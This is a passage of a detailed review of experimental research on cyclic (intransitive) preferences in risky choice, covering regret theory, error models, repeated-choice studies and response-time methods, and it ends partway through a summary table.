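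Loomes and Sugden regard such cycles as rational. In the third state, getting 1 from A feels worse to a person if she turned down C, which would have paid 3, than if she turned down B, which would have paid 2. For her, having A after rejecting C differs from having A after rejecting B, so she has no reason to value the two equally. In *Non-transitive Choice*, Humphrey (1998) responds to the money-pump argument by saying that cyclic preferences are necessary for a money pump but not sufficient, because the person could see what the trader was doing and refuse to trade.

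That reply addresses only the worry that she will go bankrupt. Anyone who thinks that only the money should matter will still find it odd that she has strict preferences among three gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) notes that most theorists, though not all, consider violating transitivity irrational.

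### The link to preference reversals

Loomes and Sugden used regret theory to explain preference reversals, which psychologists discovered in 1971. In the experiments, people compare a P-bet, which offers a good chance of a modest prize, with a $-bet, which offers a smaller chance of a larger prize. Many people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. The opposite combination is much less common.

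The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein thought people use different mental processes to price gambles and to choose between them. Between 1986 and 1988, several economists added that the methods for eliciting prices and paying participants could produce reversals even in people with transitive preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, therefore ran an experiment without prices. They added a third option C, often a sure payment, to a $-bet A and a P-bet B, and asked people only to choose between pairs.

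Suppose C is a sure payment and someone chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. She values A at more than C and B at less than C. She would therefore show the common kind of preference reversal, choosing B over A but putting a higher price on A.

One of their triples shows how regret aversion leads to this cycle.

| Option | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($-bet) | £10 | £3 | £3 |
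| B (P-bet) | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| C (sure payment) | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Under the same squaring rule, A's leads over B total 0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 2² = 3.7, and B's lead over A totals 0.3 × 4.5² = 6.1, so the person chooses B over A. Between B and C, the totals are 4.4 and 4.8, so she chooses C over B. Between A and C, they are 10.0 and 2.4, so she chooses A over C.

The reverse cycle is impossible for these options, whatever the exact shape of a regret-averse person's Q. The largest gap is A's lead over C in the first state, B's lead over A in the second, and C's lead over B in the third. All three favor the predicted cycle, and regret aversion means that the largest gap in a state counts for more than the two smaller gaps together. With some other arrangements of the payoffs, regret theory allows cycles in both directions.

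### The 1991 experiment

Loomes and colleagues randomly divided 200 people into two groups of 100. Each group answered 20 questions, 15 of which covered five triples. For four of the five triples, all three choices were on the same sheet, and people could look back and change their answers, which should have reduced careless mistakes. At the end, each person rolled a die to select one question and played their chosen gamble for real money.

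In the table below, a losing gamble pays nothing unless another amount is given. The last two columns show how many of the 100 people made each cycle.

| Triple | A | B | C | Predicted cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% chance of £18 | 60% chance of £8 | £4 for sure | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 15% chance of £18 | 30% chance of £8 | 50% chance of £4 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 40% chance of £10, otherwise £3 | 70% chance of £7.50, otherwise £1 | £5 for sure | 28 | 1 |
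| 4 | 30% chance of £15 | 55% chance of £7 | 70% chance of £6 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 18% chance of £15 | 33% chance of £7 | 42% chance of £6 | 19 | 0 |
| 6 | 40% chance of £16 | 60% chance of £9 | £4 for sure | 15 | 2 |
| 7 | 20% chance of £16 | 30% chance of £9 | 50% chance of £4 | 13 | 9 |
| 8 | 30% chance of £12, otherwise £2.50 | 70% chance of £7, otherwise £1.50 | £4.50 for sure | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 30% chance of £15 | 45% chance of £7.50 | 55% chance of £7 | 8 | 6 |
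| 10 | 18% chance of £15 | 27% chance of £7.50 | 33% chance of £7 | 13 | 11 |

Across the ten triples, people made the predicted cycle 16.9 percent of the time and the reverse cycle 3.5 percent of the time. The predicted cycle was more common in every triple, and the difference was significant in all but triples 7, 9 and 10. Of the 200 people, 98 made only predicted cycles, 19 made only reverse cycles, 11 made both kinds, and 72 made none. If the two directions were equally likely, the probability of a split as uneven as 98 to 19 would be less than one in ten trillion.

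The cycles didn't depend on a special attraction to certainty. Every chance of winning in Triple 2 is half what it is in Triple 1, so no option guarantees a win, but the predicted cycle was almost as common.

### Why a lopsided count is weak evidence

Loomes and colleagues argued that people who were indifferent, or who made random errors, should produce both cycles equally often. But *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) points out that random errors can easily produce one cycle far more often than the other.

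Suppose someone truly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. She chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A if she errs only between A and C, which has a probability of .9 × .9 × .3, or 24.3 percent. She chooses the reverse cycle if she errs only on the other two pairs, which has a probability of .1 × .1 × .7, or 0.7 percent. The first cycle is therefore about 35 times as common as the reverse, although her preferences are transitive.

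Something similar could have happened in 1991. In eight of the ten triples, the most common set of answers was the ranking C, B, A. Someone with this ranking makes the predicted cycle if she errs only between A and C, but she must make two errors to produce the reverse cycle. Across all the triples, 577 sets of answers were rankings one error away from the predicted cycle, and only 219 were one error away from the reverse. Even if every choice had the same error rate, we should expect more than twice as many predicted cycles as reverse ones. People actually made nearly five times as many, so errors can explain this only if some choices had higher error rates than others.

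In 1993, the economists Sopher and Gigliotti proposed a model with a separate error rate for each choice. Birnbaum and Schmidt applied it to the data from Triple 4. (Their table lists 200 people instead of 100, but the proportions are correct.) The model reproduced the results almost exactly if everyone had a transitive ranking and the error rates were 1 percent between A and B, 9 percent between B and C, and 31 percent between A and C. It also reproduced them if nobody made errors and 23 percent of people had cyclic preferences. If everyone was transitive and the error rates were equal, the model produced only half as many of the predicted cycles as people had made. Each person had answered each question only once, so Birnbaum and Schmidt couldn't tell from the data which assumptions were right.

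The main difficulty with explaining the cycles by error alone is that it requires high error rates. A person with a transitive ranking must make at least one error to produce a cycle, so she can't produce a given cycle more often than her highest error rate on the three choices. Leaving aside sampling luck, error alone can explain the 28 percent in Triple 3 only if people chose wrongly at least 28 percent of the time in one of the three choices. If they had been asked that question again, at least 40 percent would have given a different answer. That is a lot for people who could see all three choices at once and correct their answers, but nobody was asked twice, so the experiment didn't test this.

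### One prize shown in two parts

The way the experimenters displayed the gambles could also have produced the cycles. They showed each choice as a grid with a column for each range of winning tickets, and merged neighboring columns when neither gamble's payoff changed between them. In Triple 3, B's £7.50 prize therefore appeared in two columns, with chances of 40 and 30 percent, when people compared B with A. When they compared B with C, it appeared in one column with a chance of 70 percent.

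Earlier experiments had found that people tend to give more weight to a prize when the chance of winning it is split into two parts, which economists call an event-splitting effect. This would make B more attractive against A than against C. Humphrey explains the effect with a modified version of prospect theory, in which a person judges each column separately. If two 30 percent chances of a prize carry more weight than one 60 percent chance, a person can choose in the predicted cycle without feeling regret.

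Birnbaum and Schmidt calculated the effect in Triple 3 with a transitive model that gives each gamble one value for each way of displaying it. When B's prize is split, B has a value of 5.33 and A has a value of 4.33, so the model predicts that people will choose B. When B's prize is in one column, its value is only 3.79, so they will choose C, which has a value of 5.00. In the last choice, A's payoff of £3 is also in one column, which raises A's value to 5.01, so they will choose A over C. These three choices form the predicted cycle, even though the model's ranking of the gambles as displayed is transitive.

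Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, ran four experiments to compare the explanations. They found the same excess of predicted cycles as before and concluded that event-splitting wasn't the cause. Humphrey reports their results for the gambles in Triple 1. With the original display, 12.2 percent of people chose in the predicted cycle and 2.2 percent in the reverse. With a grid that split every prize the same way throughout, the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 percent.

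But different people saw the two displays. Humphrey points out that the groups differed significantly in how often they chose B over A, even though this question was identical in both displays. The group with the new display may have been more cautious about risk, which could have hidden an effect of event-splitting.

Starmer and Sugden also showed each gamble as a separate strip, so that the payoffs for the same tickets didn't line up in columns. According to Humphrey, the frequency of the predicted cycle fell from about 19.5 percent to about 9 percent in several of the triples. This fits regret theory, since lining up the payoffs makes it easy to see what the other gamble would have paid. It doesn't prove that people felt regret, though, because a new display can also change how often they make mistakes.

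Humphrey then ran an experiment in which 80 people at the University of Nottingham answered every version of the questions. He used three sets of payoffs. For each set, one version split B's prize in only one of its two choices, and two versions treated it the same way in both. In the nine resulting triples, between 7.5 and 17.5 percent of people made the predicted cycle, and no more than 2.5 percent made the reverse. The predicted cycle was significantly more common in eight of the nine. Larger prizes made little difference. People made 34 cycles in 240 triples with the first set of payoffs, and 31 in 240 when the prizes were 75 percent larger. Humphrey concluded that event-splitting had some influence but couldn't explain all the cycles.

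His comparison of the versions is unreliable because his table of results contradicts the design. Two of the versions in each set included the same choice between A and B, which each person answered only once, so the number of people choosing A should be the same in both. For the first set, however, the table has 24 people choosing A in one version and 15 in the other. His main result holds despite this problem, since every row of the table shows an excess of predicted cycles and two thirds of the versions had no uneven splitting.

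Humphrey's evidence still consists of lopsided counts, so it is open to the same objection as the 1991 results. It is also easier to explain by error, because the predicted cycle never exceeded 17.5 percent, which would require much lower error rates than Triple 3.

### Asking each question twice

Birnbaum and Schmidt dealt with both problems. They displayed every gamble in the same three columns, which ruled out event-splitting, and asked every question twice to estimate error rates with the true-and-error model. They chose Triple 3, which had produced the most cycles in 1991, and changed the pounds to dollars. In their first study, students in California answered on a computer. In the second, 103 students in Hannover answered on paper and also compared the gambles from Triple 1.

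The table shows how many people made each cycle in the first set of answers, in the second set, and in both.

| Sample | People | Predicted cycle: first, second, both | Reverse cycle: first, second, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Triple 3 | 313 | 25, 22, 2 | 20, 27, 4 |
| Hannover, Triple 3 | 103 | 6, 6, 3 | 7, 6, 2 |
| Hannover, Triple 1 | 103 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |

Hardly anyone in California repeated a cycle. The estimated error rates for the three choices were 13, 16 and 14 percent, and about 3 percent of people had cyclic preferences according to the model. Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that everyone in this sample could have been transitive, because allowing cycles didn't improve the fit significantly. They also called the purely transitive model's fit acceptable, although its chi-square of 14.3 is slightly above the 5 percent threshold of 14.1. Cycles probably don't explain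 the poor fit, since adding them to the model helped so little.

In Hannover, the model estimated that 7 percent of people had cyclic preferences in Triple 3 and 2 percent in Triple 1. Both estimates were significantly above zero. The students answered on paper and could check their earlier answers, so some may have repeated a cycle to be consistent. But their low error rates make it unlikely that they repeated cycles by accident, so a few may really have had cyclic preferences.

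These studies don't show that errors caused the cycles of 1991, though they are often read that way. In Triple 3, the predicted cycle was no more common than the reverse even in a single set of answers, so there was no excess for errors to explain. Birnbaum and Schmidt had failed to reproduce the original finding. Uniform columns can't fully explain this failure, because Starmer and Sugden had also used them for this triple, and 17 of their 90 participants made the predicted cycle while 6 made the reverse.

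The error rates measured in California are evidence against explaining the cycles by error alone. If people in the 1991 experiment made errors at the same rates, error alone could have produced the predicted cycle at most 16 percent of the time in Triple 3, but Loomes and colleagues observed it 28 percent of the time. Event-splitting, which the 1991 display allowed, could account for some of the difference.

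A second paper, *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010), tested 127 students and 162 people from the internet with similar options, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, a 90 percent chance of $50, and $37 for sure. A transitive model, which allows no cycles, was acceptable in all nine tests. Birnbaum and Schmidt calculated that only three people repeatedly showing the cycle they were looking for would have been enough to reject that model.

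But Birnbaum and Schmidt designed this test for two other theories, which predict the opposite cycle to regret theory. The regret prediction requires that people see what the rejected gamble would have paid in the same state, and they couldn't because each gamble was described by its own set of tickets. The result does show that people don't generally choose in cycles just because they are comparing a long shot, a likely prize and a sure payment.

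### Gambles fitted to each person

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same gambles. But people differ in their utilities and in their sensitivity to regret, so a triple of gambles that produces a cycle in one person might not in another. Baillon and colleagues therefore measured both in 54 students in Rotterdam and used the results to build triples for each student.

They began by finding amounts of money that were equally spaced in utility for the student. They looked for an amount x₁ that made the student indifferent between these two gambles:

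- a one-third chance of x₁, otherwise €11
- a one-third chance of €20, otherwise €16

They then put x₁ in place of the €20 and looked for the next amount, x₂, and so on up to x₅. Each step up in the prize exactly makes up for receiving €11 instead of €16, so the steps must be equal in utility, whatever the shape of Q. Starting from €20, the average amounts were €33.00, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.

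Baillon and colleagues next measured Q. They looked for the amount z that made each student indifferent between two gambles. The first paid x₄ with probability p and €20 otherwise, and the second paid x₃ with probability p and z otherwise. So the first gamble pays one step more with probability p, and the second pays z instead of €20 the rest of the time. If p is three quarters, the student is indifferent when the difference between z and €20 counts three times as much as one step. With a linear Q, z would be three steps above €20, which is about €61. The average answer was €42.70, less than two steps above €20, so large differences did seem to count more than proportionally, as regret theory assumes. After excluding four students whose answers suggested confusion, they found this pattern in 35 of the remaining 50.

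They could then build triples that should make these students choose in cycles. Here is one of the 14 triples, which has three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A is two steps better than B in the first state and one step worse in each of the others. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A, just as in the first example of regret theory above. A regret-averse student should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

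On average, students made the predicted cycle in only 4 percent of the triples and the reverse cycle in 6.4 percent. Baillon and colleagues simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory but made errors, under 24 sets of assumptions. The simulated people made cycles in at least about a quarter of the triples, and in about half under the more realistic assumptions. A weak test therefore does not explain why the students made so few cycles.

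The few cycles that occurred could have come from errors. When the experimenters repeated some of these choices, students changed their answer 27 percent of the time, which implies an average error rate of about 16 percent. Students with firm rankings and that error rate would make a cycle in roughly 13 percent of triples, slightly more often than they actually did.

The students' choices showed a trace of the pattern that regret theory predicts. Among students whose Q was clearly not linear, greater regret aversion went with more predicted cycles, and the opposite curvature went with more reverse cycles, though none of these students made more than three cycles in the 14 triples. Across all the students, those with a more strongly curved Q didn't make more predicted cycles.

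The students' measured regret aversion may instead reflect giving probabilities too much or too little weight, as prospect theory describes. The average answer of €42.70 fits someone who feels no regret but treats a 75 percent chance as if it were about 64 percent. Baillon and colleagues fitted prospect theory to each student in this way and found that it predicted the later choices better than the intransitive theories did, although it was clearly wrong in some triples.

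They also suggest that the test gambles may have been too complicated. They had measured Q with gambles that had two payoffs, but most gambles in the triples had three, and people may fall back on simple rules when a choice is hard. One triple allows a rough check, because its gambles had at most two different payoffs and one gamble was a sure payment, as in many of the 1991 triples. Only 4 percent of the students made the predicted cycle on that triple, and 2 percent made the reverse cycle.

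## Which cycles remain once error is measured?

When researchers ask each question twice, few people repeat a cycle among Tversky's gambles or among gambles designed to test regret theory. The highest estimates of cycling from repeated questions come from experiments on the rule of choosing whichever option will probably pay more. This rule can lead to cycles because of a paradox in probability that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described in 1959.

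### Lotteries that beat each other in a circle

Each of these lotteries has three equally likely prizes.

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Drawing one prize from A and one from B gives nine equally likely combinations. A's 9 beats all three of B's prizes, and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, so A wins in five of the nine. B's 8 beats all of C's prizes and its 6 beats two of them, so B also wins in five of nine against C. But C also beats A in five of nine, because its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats A's 2.

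Anyone who always picks the option more likely to win will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone who cares only about the average prize will be indifferent among all three.

The rule ignores how much a person wins or loses by. It favors a two-in-three chance of $11, and otherwise nothing, over a sure $10. Birnbaum reports that the economists Butler and Blavatskyy nevertheless argue that it would be reasonable to follow the rule when the stakes are very high. The rule is nearly the opposite of regret aversion, which gives large differences extra weight, so the two can predict opposite cycles among the same gambles.

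### A recipe for cycles

In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested the rule on 100 people with 11 triples of gambles. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, with at most two different amounts, and the riskier gamble in each pair had a slightly higher average. One triple looked like this:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
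| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

Gamble X beats gamble Y two times in three, Y beats gamble Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Participants made each choice twice, and between the two rounds they ranked the three gambles from best to worst, which doesn't allow a cycle.

Butler and Pogrebna analyzed the group's overall choice proportions, which can form a cycle even if nobody in the group has cyclic preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used people's repeated answers to separate errors from preferences. He estimated that, on average across the 11 triples, 11 percent of people had the predicted cycle of preferences and 18 percent had the opposite cycle (Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z).

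The opposite cycles were concentrated in three triples. The table shows these and one other, which had the clearest evidence of the predicted cycle.

| Prizes of X; Y; Z, in pounds | Made predicted cycle twice | Made opposite cycle twice | Estimated share, predicted | Estimated share, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 3; 10, 10, 10; 27, 5, 5 | 0 | 26 | 37% | 51% |
| 9, 9, 3; 6, 6, 6; 16, 4, 4 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 34% |
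| 14, 14, 2; 8, 8, 8; 21, 6, 6 | 0 | 17 | 0% | 38% |
| 12, 12, 2; 8, 8, 8; 20, 4, 4 | 7 | 5 | 20% | 9% |

The triples with top prizes of £16 and £21 provide the best evidence. The true-and-error model fits both, and random errors can't easily explain so many repeated cycles. Even if all 100 people in the £21 triple had the transitive ranking most likely to produce the opposite cycle by error, only about four would have made that cycle twice at the error rates Birnbaum estimated, but 17 did.

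The £27 triple has the most cycles, but its estimates are much less trustworthy. In the first round 59 people made the opposite cycle, and in the second 39 did. Eight people reversed all three choices between rounds, going from the opposite cycle to the predicted one. With independent errors at the estimated rates, only about one person in 500 would do this. Some people's preferences had probably changed, perhaps because of the ranking task, but the model assumes that preferences stay the same. The model's estimate of the share with the predicted cycle is also 37 percent, although nobody made that cycle twice.

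That 37 percent makes up nearly a third of the total behind the 11 percent average. Birnbaum found significant evidence of the predicted cycle in only two triples, and in one of them the most probable winner rule implies a ranking, so the cycle is evidence against the rule. People made the predicted cycle twice in only 30 of 1,100 cases (100 people, 11 triples each) and the opposite cycle twice in 88. Seven people made the predicted cycle twice in the £20 triple. If they had been following the rule, they should have made the same cycle in the other three triples in the table, but none did so twice.

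Butler and Pogrebna therefore found a way to produce cycles, but their theory doesn't explain most of them. Regret could account for cycles in the opposite direction. But Birnbaum calculated that in the £27 triple, a standard regret formula produces such a cycle only if people compare the gambles' prizes position by position, as if one draw decided both. The gambles were actually independent, so someone who won the first prize in one could have won any of the three prizes in the other.

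### The same choices, 60 times each

If 18 percent of patterns are cyclic, a few people might choose in cycles all the time, or many might do so occasionally. In April 2020, Birnbaum ran a follow-up experiment to find out which. He gave 24 students the four triples in the table above, with prizes in dollars, and asked them to make every choice twice in each of 30 short sessions over about two hours. In each choice, the color of a single marble decided the prize for both gambles. He excluded two students whose answers were close to random.

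Among the other 22, about 14 percent of the estimated preference patterns were cycles, 9 percent in the predicted direction and 5 percent in the opposite one. Twenty students had a transitive ranking as their most common pattern. But seven students showed significant evidence of a cycle in at least one triple at least part of the time.

Random errors can't plausibly explain three of these cases:

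- Participant 12 had the predicted cycle an estimated 95 percent of the time, in all four triples. This was the only student who seemed to follow the most probable winner rule throughout.
- Participant 17 made the predicted cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in the $20 and $27 triples, but ranked the gambles by average prize on 113 of 120 occasions in the other two triples.
- Participant 20 mostly had transitive preferences at first, then switched to the predicted cycle. In the last eight sessions, this student made 192 choices in random order, and every one of them fitted the cycle.

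Participant 20 is also a real example of a cycle that doesn't show up in choice proportions. Over the whole experiment, this student's proportions satisfied the triangle inequality in every triple. In the $20 triple, the student chose X over Y 45 percent of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33 percent of the time. These proportions sum to 1.78, below the inequality's limit of 2.

The other four students showed the opposite cycle about 8 to 33 percent of the time. Participant 18 showed it on 19 of 24 occasions in the last 12 sessions with the $21 triple.

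The best objection is that the experiment may have taught students rules they wouldn't use elsewhere. Nearly every question offered a safer gamble against a riskier one with a higher average payoff, and the instructions drew attention to how the prizes differed for each color. Birnbaum also included a few questions in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other for every color, such as equal chances of $10, $9 and $8 against a sure $8. Five students chose the worse gamble in these questions more than half the time, and two of them did so all 60 times. All five usually took the safer gamble in the other questions, so they had probably learned to look for the safer gamble without checking what the other one paid.

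These five students had transitive preferences in the main questions, so their mistakes didn't cause the cycles. But the mistakes show that a long run of similar questions can give people a fixed habit. Participant 20's cycle became dominant only after 21 sessions and may have been another such habit. The repeated choices are strong evidence that this student was following an intransitive rule by then, but much weaker evidence that the student had cyclic preferences about money before the experiment.

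An earlier study by Birnbaum and Diecidue (2015) provides another kind of evidence that some people follow such rules. If someone compares two gambles color by color, an experimenter can reverse that person's cycle by changing which color pays which prize, without changing the chances of any prize. Birnbaum reports that a few participants' cycles did reverse, a result that random errors wouldn't produce.

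Most people don't compare gambles color by color, however. If they did, they would ignore any color that pays the same in both gambles. Yet people preferred equal chances of $2, $40 and $44 to equal chances of $2, $10 and $98, and reversed their preference when the common prize was $108 instead of $2. Birnbaum counts more than 40 studies that found this kind of reversal. The reversal contradicts both regret theory and the most probable winner rule as general accounts of choice, even if a few people use something like them for some gambles.

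### A larger sample with hardly any cycles

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, repeated the experiment with more people and fewer questions. This time, 260 students faced the same four triples and made each choice four times. He analyzed 40 inconsistent students separately, and they showed no evidence of cycles either.

For the remaining 220, he used a more flexible version of the true-and-error model. The earlier version assumed that for any given choice, people who truly preferred X made errors as often as people who truly preferred Y. The new version allowed these error rates to differ, which might have let a transitive model explain the data, but it made almost no difference. Under both versions, cycles made up an estimated 3 percent or so of patterns, with 1 percent in the predicted direction and 2 percent in the opposite one.

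These few cycles are probably not all errors. Students answered the questions about a triple twice in one block on 1,760 occasions, and on 41 of those they made the same cycle both times. The transitive model predicts about 10 such repeats. But only eight of the 220 students had a cycle as their most common pattern, and only three of those eight made it more than five times out of 16.

For the same four triples, Birnbaum puts the share of cyclic patterns at 44 percent in Butler and Pogrebna's data and 14 percent in his experiment with 22 students. Part of the fall is to be expected, because he picked the triples with the most cycles in the earlier data, and results chosen for being high tend to be lower the next time.

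For the £27 triple, 26 of 100 people in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment made the opposite cycle twice, but in the larger follow-up this happened on only 3 of 440 occasions. Selection can't explain this difference, so something about the people or the procedure must have mattered a great deal. Birnbaum had expected deciding both prizes with one marble to produce more cycles, because it makes the gambles easier to compare color by color. His studies also left out the ranking task and recruited from a different population. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which made the difference.

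The two follow-ups are easier to compare with each other, because Birnbaum used the same instructions and recruited students the same way. The group that completed 30 sessions had many more cycles than the group that completed two blocks. The 30-session group had only 22 people, so the difference could partly be chance, but it fits the idea that some of the cycles developed during the experiment. Birnbaum concludes that cycles at a rate of 3 percent may be real but are too rare to build a general theory of choice on.

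### Cycles from noticing some mistakes and missing others

The 2016 study *Risky decision making* tested another way in which cycles might arise. In prospect theory, people first edit a choice, for example by rejecting a gamble that is obviously worse than another. If they notice this in simple choices and miss it in complicated ones, they could choose in a cycle. *Risky decision making* used these gambles:

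| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12 |
| B | 90% chance of $96, 10% chance of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12 |

Gamble A is better than gamble B because it replaces a 5 percent chance of $12 with a 5 percent chance of $14. B is better than gamble C because it replaces a 5 percent chance of $90 with a 5 percent chance of $96, so A must also be better than C. But Birnbaum reports that in earlier experiments, about 70 percent of students chose C over A. This may be because C has two large prizes and one small one, while A has one large prize and two small ones. When experimenters split the prizes so that both gambles had matching branches, nearly everyone chose A.

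According to Birnbaum, the study found only a small, though statistically significant, share of people with intransitive preferences. These gambles had seemed promising for finding cycles because most students mistakenly choose C over A. If they also recognize the better gamble in the two easy choices, they should choose A over B and B over C, which completes a cycle.

If so, most people who truly preferred C to A must also have preferred the worse gamble in one of the easy choices, since otherwise their preferences would have formed a cycle. Their preferences were transitive but mistaken. More generally, a person's ranking can be consistent and still put a worse gamble above a better one.

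### Which rule explains the choices among Tversky's gambles?

In *Violations of transitive preference* (*Psychological Review*, 2024), Ranyard and colleagues reexamined Tversky's experiment and four replications, comparing two explanations for the cycles. In their simplified additive difference model, a person weighs the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in payoff. In their other model, the person ignores differences below a threshold, as in Tversky's semiorder, but chooses with some randomness.

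The distinction matters for prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky treated the 1969 cycles as a side effect of editing, in which people drop small differences before they evaluate the gambles. This let them keep a theory in which each gamble has its own value. If people instead weigh all the differences against each other, editing can't explain the cycles, and the theory must be wrong that these people give each gamble its own value.

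Ranyard and colleagues could make predictions for only some participants. For two thirds of those, one of the two models with parameters that imply a violation of weak stochastic transitivity explained the choices best. This model fitted well and had strong support in a Bayesian comparison with a model that allows any choice probabilities. For about 20 percent of all participants, weighing the differences explained the choices significantly better than a threshold did. Most participants whose choices strongly supported an intransitive version of the additive difference model also provided strong evidence against the transitive models.

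They also summarize earlier Bayesian analyses of the four replications, which found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20 percent of participants and against a mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter. The second result matters more because it means changes of ranking alone can't explain these people's choices. But a person with one fixed ranking can also violate the mixture model by making errors.

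Birnbaum objects that an earlier analysis by Ranyard and colleagues, published in 2020, also relies only on choice proportions. It covered seven studies with 129 participants. By his account, about 30 percent of them appeared to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way that the additive difference model allows.

He also notes that the 2020 review left out his own studies of more than 1,500 unscreened people, in which cycles were rare. Tests of interactive independence in those studies count against both the additive difference model and semiorders, even for the few people who had cycles. The model may therefore describe choices among Tversky's gambles but not how people choose in general.

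We also can't use the two thirds or the 20 percent to estimate how common cycles are in the population, because Tversky and Montgomery selected participants who seemed likely to have them.

### Using response times to separate preference from noise

All these methods depend on some assumption about errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to avoid such assumptions by using response times. People usually decide faster, and contradict themselves less, when they clearly prefer one option. If noise causes a cycle, at least one of the choices in it should be a close call and therefore slow.

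Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments with gambles that each offered a single prize. In the 2015 experiment by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the 2010 experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner, with four seconds per choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for it was below their median. On average, 54 percent of the majority cycles in the 2015 experiment and 90 percent in the 2010 experiment contained only fast choices.

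Their main method is stricter. It infers that a person prefers x to y if, for every time t,

P(x over y) · F(t) ≥ P(y over x) · G(t).

Here F(t) is the share of her choices of x that she made within time t, and G(t) is the same share for her choices of y. In other words, for every t, she must have chosen x within that time at least as often as y. If she chooses x more often overall but her fastest choices are for y, we can't infer her preference with this method, because a few strong impulses towards y could outweigh many weak ones towards x.

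The researchers then looked at closed chains of gambles, such as a, b, c and back to a, in which they could infer every preference. On average, 19.24 percent of these chains were cycles in the first experiment and 13.83 percent in the second. Each person's share ranged from 2 to 40 percent in the first experiment and from 0 to 50 percent in the second. The researchers consider these cycles genuine and write that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain them.

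That claim holds only if response times reflect strength of preference in the way the method assumes. Jim's adviser, for example, always picks the nearest place but teaches in a different building each day. She prefers the alumni center to the library on Monday and Friday, when it ranks one place higher, and the library to the alumni center on Wednesday, when the library ranks two places higher. If a larger gap makes her faster, her quickest choices are for the library, and the method correctly infers no preference. But if she answers equally fast every day, the method infers a genuine cycle even though each day's ranking is transitive: she prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center.

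Small samples are another problem, because the theorem behind the method is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 20 choices between two gambles, and her response times are unrelated to her answers. If we apply the condition directly to those 20 choices, it indicates a preference about 35 percent of the time. When it does so for all three pairs in a triple, the three preferences form a cycle one time in four. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used estimated distributions of response times, so the numbers for their procedure will differ, but near-indifference could still account for some of their cycles.

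The percentages cover only chains in which the method could infer every preference, which were 21 percent of chains in the first experiment and 54 percent in the second. Confirmed cycles therefore make up very roughly 4 and 8 percent of all chains. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, since some of the remaining chains may be cycles too.

A single preference can also create many cycles. Five gambles form 37 closed chains of three, four or five gambles, counting each chain once. If someone ranks the gambles consistently, except that she prefers the worst to the best, seven of the 37 chains (19 percent) are cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count chains differently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a 19 percent share of cycles need not mean that 19 percent of someone's preferences are inconsistent.

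The most frequent cycles in these data came from series of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly lower payoff for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much higher payoff, which brought them back to the first gamble. This is the reverse of the cycle Tversky predicted.

### The estimates side by side

The shares in the table below count different things. A share of people is the proportion who have a cycle, usually in only one triple or one set of gambles. A share of patterns averages over people and triples, so if there are four triples, one person with a cycle in all of them counts as much as four people with a cycle in one each. A share of chains depends on how many chains a single preference belongs to. High and low figures in different rows may therefore describe similar behavior. Several rows also overlap in their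 evidence, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used Kalenscher's data, as did Ranyard and colleagues, and three rows involve Butler and Pogrebna's gambles.

| Study | People | Options | How the study handled error | Share intransitive | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez, chances shown as numbers | 1,044 in four samples | Tversky's gambles | Each choice twice, true-and-error model | 1–5% | People, in one triple |
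| Birnbaum and Gutierrez, pies only | 361 in two samples | Tversky's gambles | Each choice twice, true-and-error model | About 6% | People, in one triple |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | Gambles like Tversky's, cash and noncash | Significance test of the mixture model | 1 of 18 | People who violated the model in any set |
| Birnbaum and Bahra | 136 | Three linked sets of gambles | Most common pattern over repeated choices | 6 of 136 | People with a cycle as their usual pattern in any set |
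| Birnbaum and Schmidt, California | 313 | One regret triple | Each choice twice, true-and-error model | About 3% | People |
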